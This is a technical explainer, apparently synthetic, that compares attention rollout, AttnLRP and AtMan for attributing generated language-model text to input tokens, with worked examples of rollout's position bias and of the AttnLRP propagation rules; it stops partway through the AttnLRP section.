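# Attribution methods for language model generation: attention rollout, AttnLRP and AtMan compared, token by token and over a whole answer

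## What does it mean to attribute a generated text to its input?

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. With a language model, the parts are tokens (words or fragments of words) and the output is a text. Someone checking a machine-written summary might use the scores to find out whether a false statement came from the source document or from a sentence the model had generated just before.

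Three methods for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, attribute text to its input in different ways. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which chains together the attention weights of successive layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the output and passes a quantity called relevance backwards through the network to the input tokens. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens the attention to one token at a time and records how much worse the model then predicts the text.

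A classifier gives one output to explain per input, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token of its answer. We therefore need to specify what the attribution scores explain before asking which method is best. Nguyen (2026) criticizes work on generative models for often leaving this unstated in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*.

### How the model arrives at a token

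An autoregressive language model works from left to right. At each step its context consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens it has already written, the generated prefix $y_{<t}$. From these it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v}\exp(\ell_t[v])}$$

Here $\ell_t[v]$ is the logit of token $v$ at step $t$. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and other rules draw one at random. The chosen token is added to the context and the process repeats.

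The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An attribution method can explain a single logit, a single log-probability or, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), the sum over the whole answer. These are different quantities. For example, a token's log-probability can fall because another token's logit has risen, even if its own logit stays the same.

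Inside the network, every position in the text has a vector, and a stack of layers refines it. Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed with learned weights. The match between one position's query and another's key gives an attention score, softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

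$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate heads, each with its own weight matrix $A$. Feed-forward blocks between the attention steps then process every position by itself. The three methods touch this machinery at different points: rollout uses only the weights $A$, AtMan changes the scores before the softmax, and AttnLRP runs back through all of it, feed-forward blocks included.

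The term $M$ is the causal mask. In its usual form, given in *Attamba* (2024), $M_{ij}$ is 0 when position $j$ is at or before position $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens get an attention weight of exactly zero. Text encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) defines both masked and unmasked attention.

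### The attribution map and the attribution table

An attribution map is a list of scores, one per context token, for a stated target, which is the generated token or span being explained. The target score is the number that represents the target, such as a logit or log-probability. The analyst must choose whether to score only the prompt tokens or those in the generated prefix as well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also allows scores for whole sentences or paragraphs, or for a supplied document but not the question that follows it.

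Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each generation step is a classification with the vocabulary as the set of classes. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a step. Applying the method at every step yields per-step scores, which form an attribution table with one row per generated token and one column per context token. The left columns are for prompt tokens and the right columns are for generated tokens. Scores fill only a triangle of the right columns, because no token can contribute to its own prediction or to an earlier one.

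A small example comes from Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, which presents a software library for attributing generated text. A translation model, M2M-100, turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan". The pronoun is wrong, since "zijn" means "his". Sarti and colleagues scored each step with a simple gradient method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the output. Their scores, with a row for each generated token, were:

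| Generated token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

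In the row for "zijn", the English word "teacher" gets only 0.03, while the Dutch "leraar", the masculine word for a teacher, gets 0.13. The model may therefore have taken the gender from its own earlier word choice. Sarti and colleagues offer such readings as hypotheses about the model's behaviour. The English columns alone would not have revealed this possibility. Making a single map for the whole sentence requires collapsing the table, and there is more than one way to do that.

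### Three questions about "noir"

Nguyen illustrates the same difficulty with a single word. Given the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."*, the model generates "Le chien est noir." The attribution method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The model, prompt, answer and method stay the same throughout.

Suppose every earlier token receives a score for how much it helped the model predict "noir". Most of the score goes to "Le chien est" ("The dog is"). That result is valid, because those words narrow down what can follow in a French sentence, and the model does use them.

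If "noir" is still the target but only the prompt is eligible for attribution, "black" gets the highest score. The French words stay in the context at their actual values, so they still affect the prediction, but the method no longer varies or scores them.

The target can also be the whole sentence, with its summed log-probability as the target score and only the prompt's tokens eligible to receive scores. The map then covers the prompt's effect on the entire answer. "Dog" can earn a score through its effect on "chien", and "black" through its effect on "noir". The instruction to translate into French can earn one through all four words, since none of them would be likely without it.

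None of these maps is the one true map, and Nguyen warns against reading one as if it were another. In his example, someone finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary and runs an attribution method on the offending token, scoring both the source document and the partial summary. Most of the score falls on the summary's own preceding words. This does not show that the source document played no part, since recent words nearly always help to predict the next one, whatever the document contributed. Nguyen calls this mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy. To learn which passage of the document lies behind the invention, one has to hold the partial summary fixed and score the document alone. Nguyen also measured how much such choices change the ranking of the prompt tokens.

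### Two senses of "post hoc"

In the wider literature, a "post hoc" method explains an existing model from outside. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts such methods with models meant to be interpretable from the start. Rollout, AttnLRP and AtMan are all post hoc in this sense, because they are applied to a trained model without retraining it.

Usage varies. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reserves the phrase for gradient-based methods and treats rollout as closer to a direct readout, because attention matrices are part of how the network routes information. This fairly describes where rollout gets its numbers, but it does not make them a better explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need checking, using attention as their example.

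The other sense concerns timing and scope. A single post hoc map covers a whole answer and is computed once the answer is complete, because the answer's log-probability is not defined until the last token is generated. Per-step scores could in principle appear alongside the text as the model generates it. They can also be computed afterwards, even though each step had its own context and internal state, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the states at earlier positions.

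After a model has generated "Le chien est noir", with each word as one token, we can run it once over the prompt and all four tokens. In the first layer, the vector at "est" depends only on positions up to and including "est", because the mask gives "noir" a weight of zero. That vector is therefore the same as it was before "noir" was generated. The same holds for every earlier position, so the second layer's inputs at "est" are also unchanged, and the argument repeats up to the logits. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the mask forces the logits at a position to depend only on the tokens up to that position. The logits used to generate "noir" are therefore those at "est", the logits for "est" are those at "chien", and the logits for "Le" are those at the last position of the prompt.

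Teacher forcing means running a model over text that is already complete and reading off its prediction at every position. The term comes from training, where, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the context for each prediction always comes from the data rather than the model's own output. This allows training to process all positions in parallel. *Lossless Acceleration for Seq2seq Generation with Aggressive Decoding* (2022) contrasts this with generation, which has to go one token at a time because the next token is not yet known. For attribution, the supplied text is the answer the model gave earlier. Teacher forcing works the same way whether that answer was decoded greedily or randomly, because it takes the chosen tokens as given.

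We can therefore compute a full attribution table after the answer is finished. The library by Sarti and colleagues generates the text first, then attributes it step by step. It can also attribute text that the user supplies, though they caution that results are less dependable when that text is very unlike what the model would write. This problem doesn't arise when the model generated the text itself. One forward pass over the finished text recovers the internal states, but some methods need more passes to compute scores. AttnLRP needs a backward pass from the target it explains, and AtMan needs further forward passes with tokens suppressed.

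The equivalence is exact in theory but only approximate on a computer, because floating-point addition gives slightly different results when the order of the terms changes. During generation, software normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that in 16-bit arithmetic, the cached and uncached computations diverge systematically and can produce different token sequences. *Vosti* (2026) identifies server-side causes too, such as which other requests share a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that rounding can swap the order of two nearly tied candidate tokens, and that 32-bit arithmetic almost removes the variation.

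Teacher forcing prevents the replay from producing a different answer, leaving only a small error in the logits. This error probably matters little for most tokens, but users of greedy decoding can check that each token of the answer still ranks first in the replay.

### Checking a map

When two methods give different maps for the same target and the same eligible tokens, the usual way to choose between them is the deletion test. Tokens are removed or replaced with neutral filler one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and the target score is measured after each step. If the map has found the tokens the model relied on, the target score should drop sharply early on. Achtibat and colleagues also remove the lowest-scored tokens first, which should have little effect at the start. They measure the area between the two curves, so a good map needs the target score to fall quickly in the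 first order and slowly in the second.

For generated text, an attribution map and the test of that map must measure the same effect. Nguyen sensibly proposes perturbing only the eligible tokens, leaving everything else in place, and re-scoring the original answer. If the target is "noir" and only the prompt is eligible, one may delete "black" but must leave "Le chien est" in place, then re-score "noir". If the model wrote a new answer to the perturbed prompt instead, the test would not measure how the deletion affects the original answer's score.

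Removing words leaves a sentence unlike the text the model was trained on, so the score may drop because the input is strange rather than because a needed word is missing. The choice of filler also affects the score. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the test also assumes different parts of the input contribute independently. If a document states a date twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, even though the answer depends on one of them. AtMan's single-token suppression has the same problem with redundant inputs, as Deiseroth and colleagues note.

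The deletion test tries to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the more convincing maps and make better decisions, even though none of the maps would reflect how the model reached its output.

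Comparing an attribution map with human labels tests its plausibility. A popular source of labels is SQuAD, in which annotators marked the answers to questions about short passages. Achtibat and colleagues check whether the highest-scored token lies inside the marked words. They call this a test of plausibility and concede that it assumes the model used only those words, which is "not entirely accurate". Deiseroth and colleagues use SQuAD labels as the ground truth for their main language experiment, arguing that they picked tasks of pure information recall, where the place to look is hardly in dispute. This defence is reasonable but limited, because a model may know a famous date from its training and barely use the passage. A faithful map would then score badly against the labels, while an unfaithful one would score well.

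Nobody can check an attribution map directly against a model's reasoning process, because that process can't be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, on a particular task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use, rather than sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful.

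## What does attention rollout score at each step?

In the upper layers of a transformer, the vector at each position combines information from many tokens. A position can therefore receive a large attention weight in the last layer even if its vector carries little information about the input token at that position. Attention rollout accounts for this by tracing the attention weights back through every layer to the input.

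### How rollout turns attention weights into scores

Abnar and Zuidema, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, first average the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix $A^{(l)}$ for layer $l$. They then account for the residual connection, which adds the input of the attention step to its output. Because of this connection, a position keeps its old vector and adds whatever it gathers from elsewhere. To represent it, they mix $A^{(l)}$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

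$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Finally, they multiply the mixed matrices, with the last layer on the left:

$$P = R^{(L)}R^{(L-1)}\cdots R^{(1)}$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ at position $i$. Each row of $P$ sums to one, so rollout divides a fixed total among the tokens.

This example uses a two-layer model with a causal mask and the context "The dog is". The attention weights below are invented, and each row lists the weights on "The", "dog" and "is" in that order.

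| Position | Layer 1 attention | Layer 1 mixed | Layer 2 attention | Layer 2 mixed | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| is | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.75 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.3, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.3225, 0.4875 |

The score of "The" in the bottom row is the sum over three paths that start from "is" in layer 2. The first goes straight to "The" (0.05 × 1), the second goes through "dog" (0.3 × 0.25), and the third stays at "is" and reaches "The" in layer 1 (0.65 × 0.1). The total is 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.065 = 0.19.

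The half-and-half mixing has a large effect on the result. If we multiply the two attention matrices without the identity, the bottom row becomes 0.46, 0.39, 0.15, which reverses the ranking of the three tokens. The one-half proportion is a convention and is not determined by the model.

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so a token can get a high score even if its value vector is tiny. Its scores are never negative, so rollout cannot show that a token made a prediction less likely.

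### The original tests and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". The model had six layers with eight heads each and was right 96% of the time. It had no causal mask. A special classification token collected information from the whole phrase, and the classifier took that token's final vector as input.

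"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" ranks words by how much the probability of the correct answer changes when each one is replaced with an "unknown" token. It compares this ranking, and a second one from input gradients, with the attention scores of the classification token on 2,000 test examples. The comparison uses rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated.

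| Scores compared | Correlation with word replacement | Correlation with input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow through all six layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout does much better than raw attention from the last layer, but hardly better than raw attention from the first. The correlations also varied widely between examples, and rollout's correlation with word replacement had a standard deviation of 0.24. On a second model, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for last-layer attention. These results are modest evidence for rollout, even on the kind of model it was designed for.

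Attention flow, the other method in the table, uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry between it and the chosen position. Each path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, the paths from "is" to "The" carry 0.05, 0.25 and 0.1, so "The" scores 0.40. "Dog" scores 0.45 and "is" scores 0.65. The scores add up to more than one because the method computes each token's flow separately.

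Abnar and Zuidema considered attention flow more reliable than rollout, but they estimated that its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout. Deiseroth and colleagues judged that flow requires too much computation to evaluate on large language models.

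### Why the first token gains weight with depth

In decoders, the causally masked models that generate text, later tokens are hidden from earlier ones. This biases attention towards the start of the text, which in turn biases both rollout and flow. At the end of their paper on rollout, Abnar and Zuidema warn of this problem and advise normalising first for the receptive field, the set of positions that each token can attend to.

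The bias in the example arises because "The" can attend only to itself, so its row is 1, 0, 0 in every layer, with or without the identity. Rollout is equivalent to a random walk that starts at "is" in the top layer and chooses a position at each layer below according to the mixed weights. Each token's score is the probability that the walk ends there. The walk can always move from "dog" or "is" to "The", but it can never leave "The", so "The" is an absorbing state of this Markov chain.

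If a deeper model repeats the same two layers, the bottom row changes as follows:

| Number of layers | The | dog | is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Adding a layer at the input end can never lower the first token's share, but adding one at the output end could, for instance if "is" attended mainly to a position that had taken very little from "The". *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that an extra output layer does not lower the share if earlier positions always place at least as much weight on any opening stretch of the text as later positions do. The paper found that this condition nearly always held in attention patterns averaged over many texts, though a single prompt could depart from it more.

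Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a causal, attention-only model with no residual connections, the first token's share approaches one as layers accumulate, while every other token's share shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the model's weights are bounded, which keeps each permitted attention weight above some minimum. Limiting attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows this concentration but doesn't stop it.

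Some models counteract the drift by penalising attention to distant tokens. For a penalty that grows by $m$ with every token of distance, Wu and colleagues calculate that the cumulative weight after $t$ layers peaks about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 62 after 40. Each layer still favours the nearest tokens, but the cumulative peak moves further towards the start as layers are added.

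Even with residual connections, standard rollout puts all the weight on the first token in the limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues extend the limit result to models with these connections and find that the outcome depends on the sum of the attention shares over all layers. Later tokens keep some weight if the sum is finite, but the first token gets all of it if the sum grows without bound. Rollout gives attention a share of one half in every layer, so its sum grows without bound.

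One simple way to follow the advice about receptive fields is to divide each score by the score the token would get if every position spread its attention evenly. This procedure is not from the original paper. In the two-layer example, even attention gives 0.32 for "The", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.44 for "is". Dividing the actual scores by these gives 0.59, 1.37 and 1.10. "Dog" now ranks first, so the correction can change which word an analyst would pick out.

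### Rows that become copies of each other

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied the same multiplication in models without a causal mask. Their transformers predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. They ask how different the rows of the rollout matrix remain as the model gets deeper, and measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient:

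$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap. For rollout matrices averaged over the test data, it was 0.17 in models with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Yet the models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

These values are close to one halving per layer, since $(1/2)^{20}$ is about 0.00000095. Half-and-half mixing would exactly halve the coefficient at each layer if every position had the same attention weights, because then only the identity matrix would keep the rows apart. Much of the contraction therefore seems to come from the rollout formula itself. Biccari and colleagues derive an upper bound on the coefficient, but point out that the bound alone does not prove that the coefficient must fall with depth in every model.

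They also stress that identical rows need not favour any one token. The common row could be even or put all its weight on one input. In their models it was uneven but fairly close to even. With a causal mask, the first row is always 1, 0, 0 and so on, so if all the rows converge, they must converge to that one. In the example, $\kappa$ equals the share of the last position's weight that has not yet gone to "The", which is 0.81 with 2 layers and 0.04 with 16.

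In a deep decoder, rollout's rows can become so alike that they show very little of how the model's use of the context changes from one generated token to the next. Per-step scores are meant to show that change, so for someone reading an attribution table, this similarity matters more than the bias towards the start.

### Do real decoders favour the first token this strongly?

The drift that rollout shows might be a real property of causal models. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task in which the right answer was equally likely to appear at any position. In tests, the networks still did better when the answer came early, and deeper networks had a stronger bias toward early positions.

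Full-sized language models behave differently. Herasimchyk and colleagues examined ten decoder-only models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Using 1,000 educational web texts cut to 256 tokens, they measured how sensitive the probability of the predicted next token was to a small change in each input token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. The average influence was often U-shaped, with tokens at the beginning and end of the text having more influence than those in the middle.

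They then compared this profile with those from different versions of rollout, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the weight must move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn one profile into the other. Half-and-half mixing gave distances between 0.57 and 0.65. Leaving out the residual connection gave 0.58 to 0.66, so adding the identity matrix made almost no difference.

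A rough calculation suggests why. If attention were spread evenly, each jump would on average halve the distance to the start of the text. Half-and-half mixing gives about 18 jumps in a 36-layer model, and 8 are enough to get from position 256 to position 1.

Herasimchyk and colleagues got much closer to the measured influence by estimating attention's share separately for each layer. Let $X$ be the vectors before the attention step, $U$ the update that attention adds and $X'$ the result. Attention's share is then

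$$\lambda = \frac{\|X'\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\|X'\|}$$

where the double bars denote the overall length. If the lengths of $X$, $U$ and $X'$ are 10, 2 and 11, attention gets a share of 0.14 instead of 0.5. With this change the distances fell to between 0.02 and 0.15. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average was 0.09, against 0.60 for half-and-half mixing.

This is good evidence that the fixed half is wrong for large decoders and that most of the collapse onto the first token is an artefact, but it is weaker evidence about the scores for any particular prompt. The profiles are averages over many texts, and the researchers modified the models' attention weights before putting them into the formula. For one family of models they removed the effect of content, leaving only that of position, and for the other they included the value vectors. Their adaptive version may therefore describe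 the average text well but still pick out the wrong word in a given sentence.

### Which row belongs to which generated token

A single teacher-forced pass supplies all the attention matrices that rollout needs, so one multiplication yields a complete set of per-step maps.

The row for token $t$ is at position $t-1$, as are the logits for that token. If the model generated "is" in the example, the row that led to it is the one at "dog", with 0.4 for "The" and 0.6 for "dog". The row at "is", which is easy to read by mistake, applies to the next token. It gives almost half of its total to "is" itself, which was not yet in the context when the model generated it.

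Deiseroth and colleagues may have made this off-by-one mistake when they adapted rollout to generative models for comparison with AtMan. They appended the target to the prompt and aggregated the attention "over those last target sequence positions". Taken literally, for a three-token target, this would include two of the correct rows but leave out the row at the end of the prompt, which predicts the first target token. It would also add the row at the last target token, which predicts the token after the target. For a one-token target, it would use only a wrong row. However, their description is a single sentence, and "target sequence positions" could also mean the positions at which the model predicts the target, in which case the rows would be right.

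The error would matter most for short answers, and the answers in their SQuAD experiment averaged 3.4 tokens. It might matter less than expected in deep models, where neighbouring rows can be nearly identical. Their model processes an image as a series of patches placed before the text. On images, they also found that scores were heavily concentrated on the last two patches, and they suspected the causal mask. The mask cannot be the whole explanation, because on its own it pushes weight towards the first patch. Rollout scored far below AtMan in their tests.

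Even the correct row does not explain why the model chose a particular token. The row at "is" has the same three scores whether the next token is "black", "hungry" or "Tuesday". Rollout does not use the step that turns the final vector into logits, so its scores cannot depend on which logit is being explained. In this report's terms, a rollout row is a map for a position, which the analyst labels with a target afterwards.

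### Adding a target with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), make the same criticism of rollout for classifiers: its result stays the same whichever class one asks about. Their remedy keeps the multiplication across layers but changes the matrices. They choose a target logit and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight, which tells them how the logit would respond if that weight rose slightly. They also pass relevance back from the target through the network. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they multiply the gradient $\nabla A$ by the relevance $\rho$ entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity:

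$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot \rho^{(l,h)}\right)^{+}$$

Suppose that more attention from "is" to "dog" would raise the logit of "barking" but lower that of "Tuesday". If the relevance of that link is positive for both targets, the link counts towards the map for "barking" but not the map for "Tuesday", so the two words get different maps from the same context.

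For generated text, this method starts from the logit of the chosen token and uses the row at the position that predicted it. Each generated token needs its own backward pass, whereas plain rollout needs none. Deiseroth and colleagues applied it to generative models this way, running a backward pass for each target token. The rows no longer sum to one, so the proofs about the first token do not directly apply, but the bias may remain.

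Setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the target. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), a study of models with a classification token, proposes keeping the full gradient with its sign. It also tries the gradient's absolute value, which is meant to remove the classifier's influence and isolate the behaviour of attention. The signed version is more useful for explaining why a model wrote one word rather than another, because the absolute value treats a link that favours the word the same as a link that counts against it.

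## What does AttnLRP score for each generated token?

AttnLRP takes the logit of one generated token and divides it among the tokens in the context, working backwards through the feed-forward blocks and value vectors as well as the attention weights. Rollout traces attention weights and needs gradients to explain a particular token.

### Starting from one logit

AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique from 2015 that began with image classifiers. LRP assigns relevance to the output neuron, normally equal to that neuron's value, and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the principle for a language model as

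$$\sum_t R_t^{0} = \sum_t R_t^{1} = \cdots = \sum_t R_t^{L} = \ell[w]$$

where $R_t^{l}$ is the relevance at position $t$ in layer $l$, and $\ell[w]$ is the logit of the chosen token $w$. This is conservation: every layer holds the same total. If it held exactly, a token with a score of 3 would account for a quarter of a logit of 12.

To explain a token in a finished answer, we run the model once with teacher forcing and take that token's logit at the position just before it. The backward pass starts from this logit, with zero relevance at all other outputs, and gives each context token one relevance value per embedding entry. The sum of these values is the context token's score. The scores form one row of the attribution table, covering the prompt and the generated prefix. A complete table needs a backward pass for each generated token, although one pass can also explain the sum of several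 tokens' logits. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the next-token logit to find which parts of a prompt contribute to the algorithms that a language model writes.

Input tokens that support the chosen token get positive scores, and those that count against it get negative scores. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, a model answers "18" to a question about a quantity. AttnLRP gives the highest score to "18" in the passage, and a mixture of positive and negative scores to other information such as "27.7", "132" and "average". The researchers conjecture that the model was contrasting the candidates, but they did not test this.

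AttnLRP starts from the logit rather than the probability because the gradient of the final softmax is close to zero when a token's probability is close to one, so almost no relevance would pass back through it. The AttnLRP paper suggests raising the softmax temperature, which flattens the probabilities, but leaves this case to future work.

Using logits also has a drawback, because adding the same number to all of them can change the attributions without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this in image classifiers by adding a number that depends on the activations in one corner of the last pooling layer. The demonstration mainly concerns gradient methods, but the paper argues that many of its points extend to LRP.

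Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because a number added to both cancels. Arras and colleagues do this for the logits of two verb forms in a test of subject-verb agreement. The map then shows why the model scored "are" higher than "is", which is often more useful than explaining the logit for "are" alone.

### The rules for each operation

Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules by replacing each operation in the network with a linear approximation:

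$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}x_i + \tilde b_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and $\tilde b_j$ is whatever remains, which they call the bias term. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}x_i}{f_j(x)}\,R_j$$

In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The bias term keeps its own share, which goes no further.

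For a linear layer, $J_{ji}$ is the weight. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron and its bias contributes 1, so the output is 5. If the output has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 6 and −2 and the bias keeps 1. An input can therefore receive more relevance than the output has when another contribution is negative.

An activation function turns one number into another, so its single input receives all the relevance. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size or spread. Linearising this division at the actual input would assign nearly all the relevance to the bias term, so AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through the division unchanged. The other steps in a normalisation layer, such as multiplying by learned weights, follow the linear rule.

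Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights $A$ and the values $V$. If we applied the linear rule to each factor while holding the other fixed, both would receive the full relevance and the total would double. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}}R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}}R_{jp}$$

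Shapley values also give each factor half. They divide a result among its contributors by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they can be added. Since the product is zero if either factor is zero, the two factors get equal shares. AttnLRP uses the same rule when queries are multiplied by keys, and in the gated feed-forward blocks of models such as LLaMA, which multiply two vectors entry by entry.

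The remaining operation is the softmax. If $x_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance that this weight has received, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as multiplying the input by its gradient, as Arras and colleagues point out. It does not conserve relevance among the scores, because some of the relevance goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ scores gives each a weight of $1/N$ even when all the scores are zero, much as a linear layer with a bias gives a non-zero output for zero input.

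Earlier versions of LRP used stricter rules, which either shared the bias term equally among the scores or passed each weight's relevance straight to its own score. Both rules can give relevance to a score that is zero, and the next step backwards then divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues tried these rules on LLaMA 2 7B with a passage about Mount Everest. Relevances reached $10^{15}$ in size, compared with about 4 for AttnLRP, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

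AttnLRP's token scores add up to the logit only if we also count the relevance kept by the bias terms, so a token's score is not an exact percentage of the logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that LRP conserves relevance by construction, but for AttnLRP this holds only when the total includes the bias terms. Arras and colleagues recommend setting a model's biases to zero to check that an LRP implementation conserves the total. That check cannot remove the softmax's bias term, which is not a model parameter.

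### Two tokens and one attention head

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and each value vector is a single number, 1 for the first token and 6 for the second. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and we give it a relevance of 2.

The two products are 0.8 and 1.2. Each is split equally between its attention weight and its value, so the two weights receive 0.4 and 0.6, and the two values receive the same amounts.

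AttnLRP then passes the weights' relevance, 0.4 and 0.6, back through the softmax. Attention scores of 1.386 and 0 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because $e^{1.386}$ is about 4. The first score's relevance is 1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.554, and the second's is 0 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0. The total relevance is 1, so the bias term gets 1 − (−0.554) = 1.554.

But scores of 0 and −1.386 produce exactly the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them:

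| Attention scores | Attention weights | Relevance of the scores | Absorbed by the bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.554, 0 | 1.554 |
| 0, −1.386 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, −0.554 | 1.554 |

The negative relevance has moved to the other token, although the head's output is identical. With the first pair of scores, the negative sign is easy to interpret, because more attention to the first token would lower the output from 2 towards that token's value of 1. With the second pair, a higher score for the token with negative relevance would raise the output.

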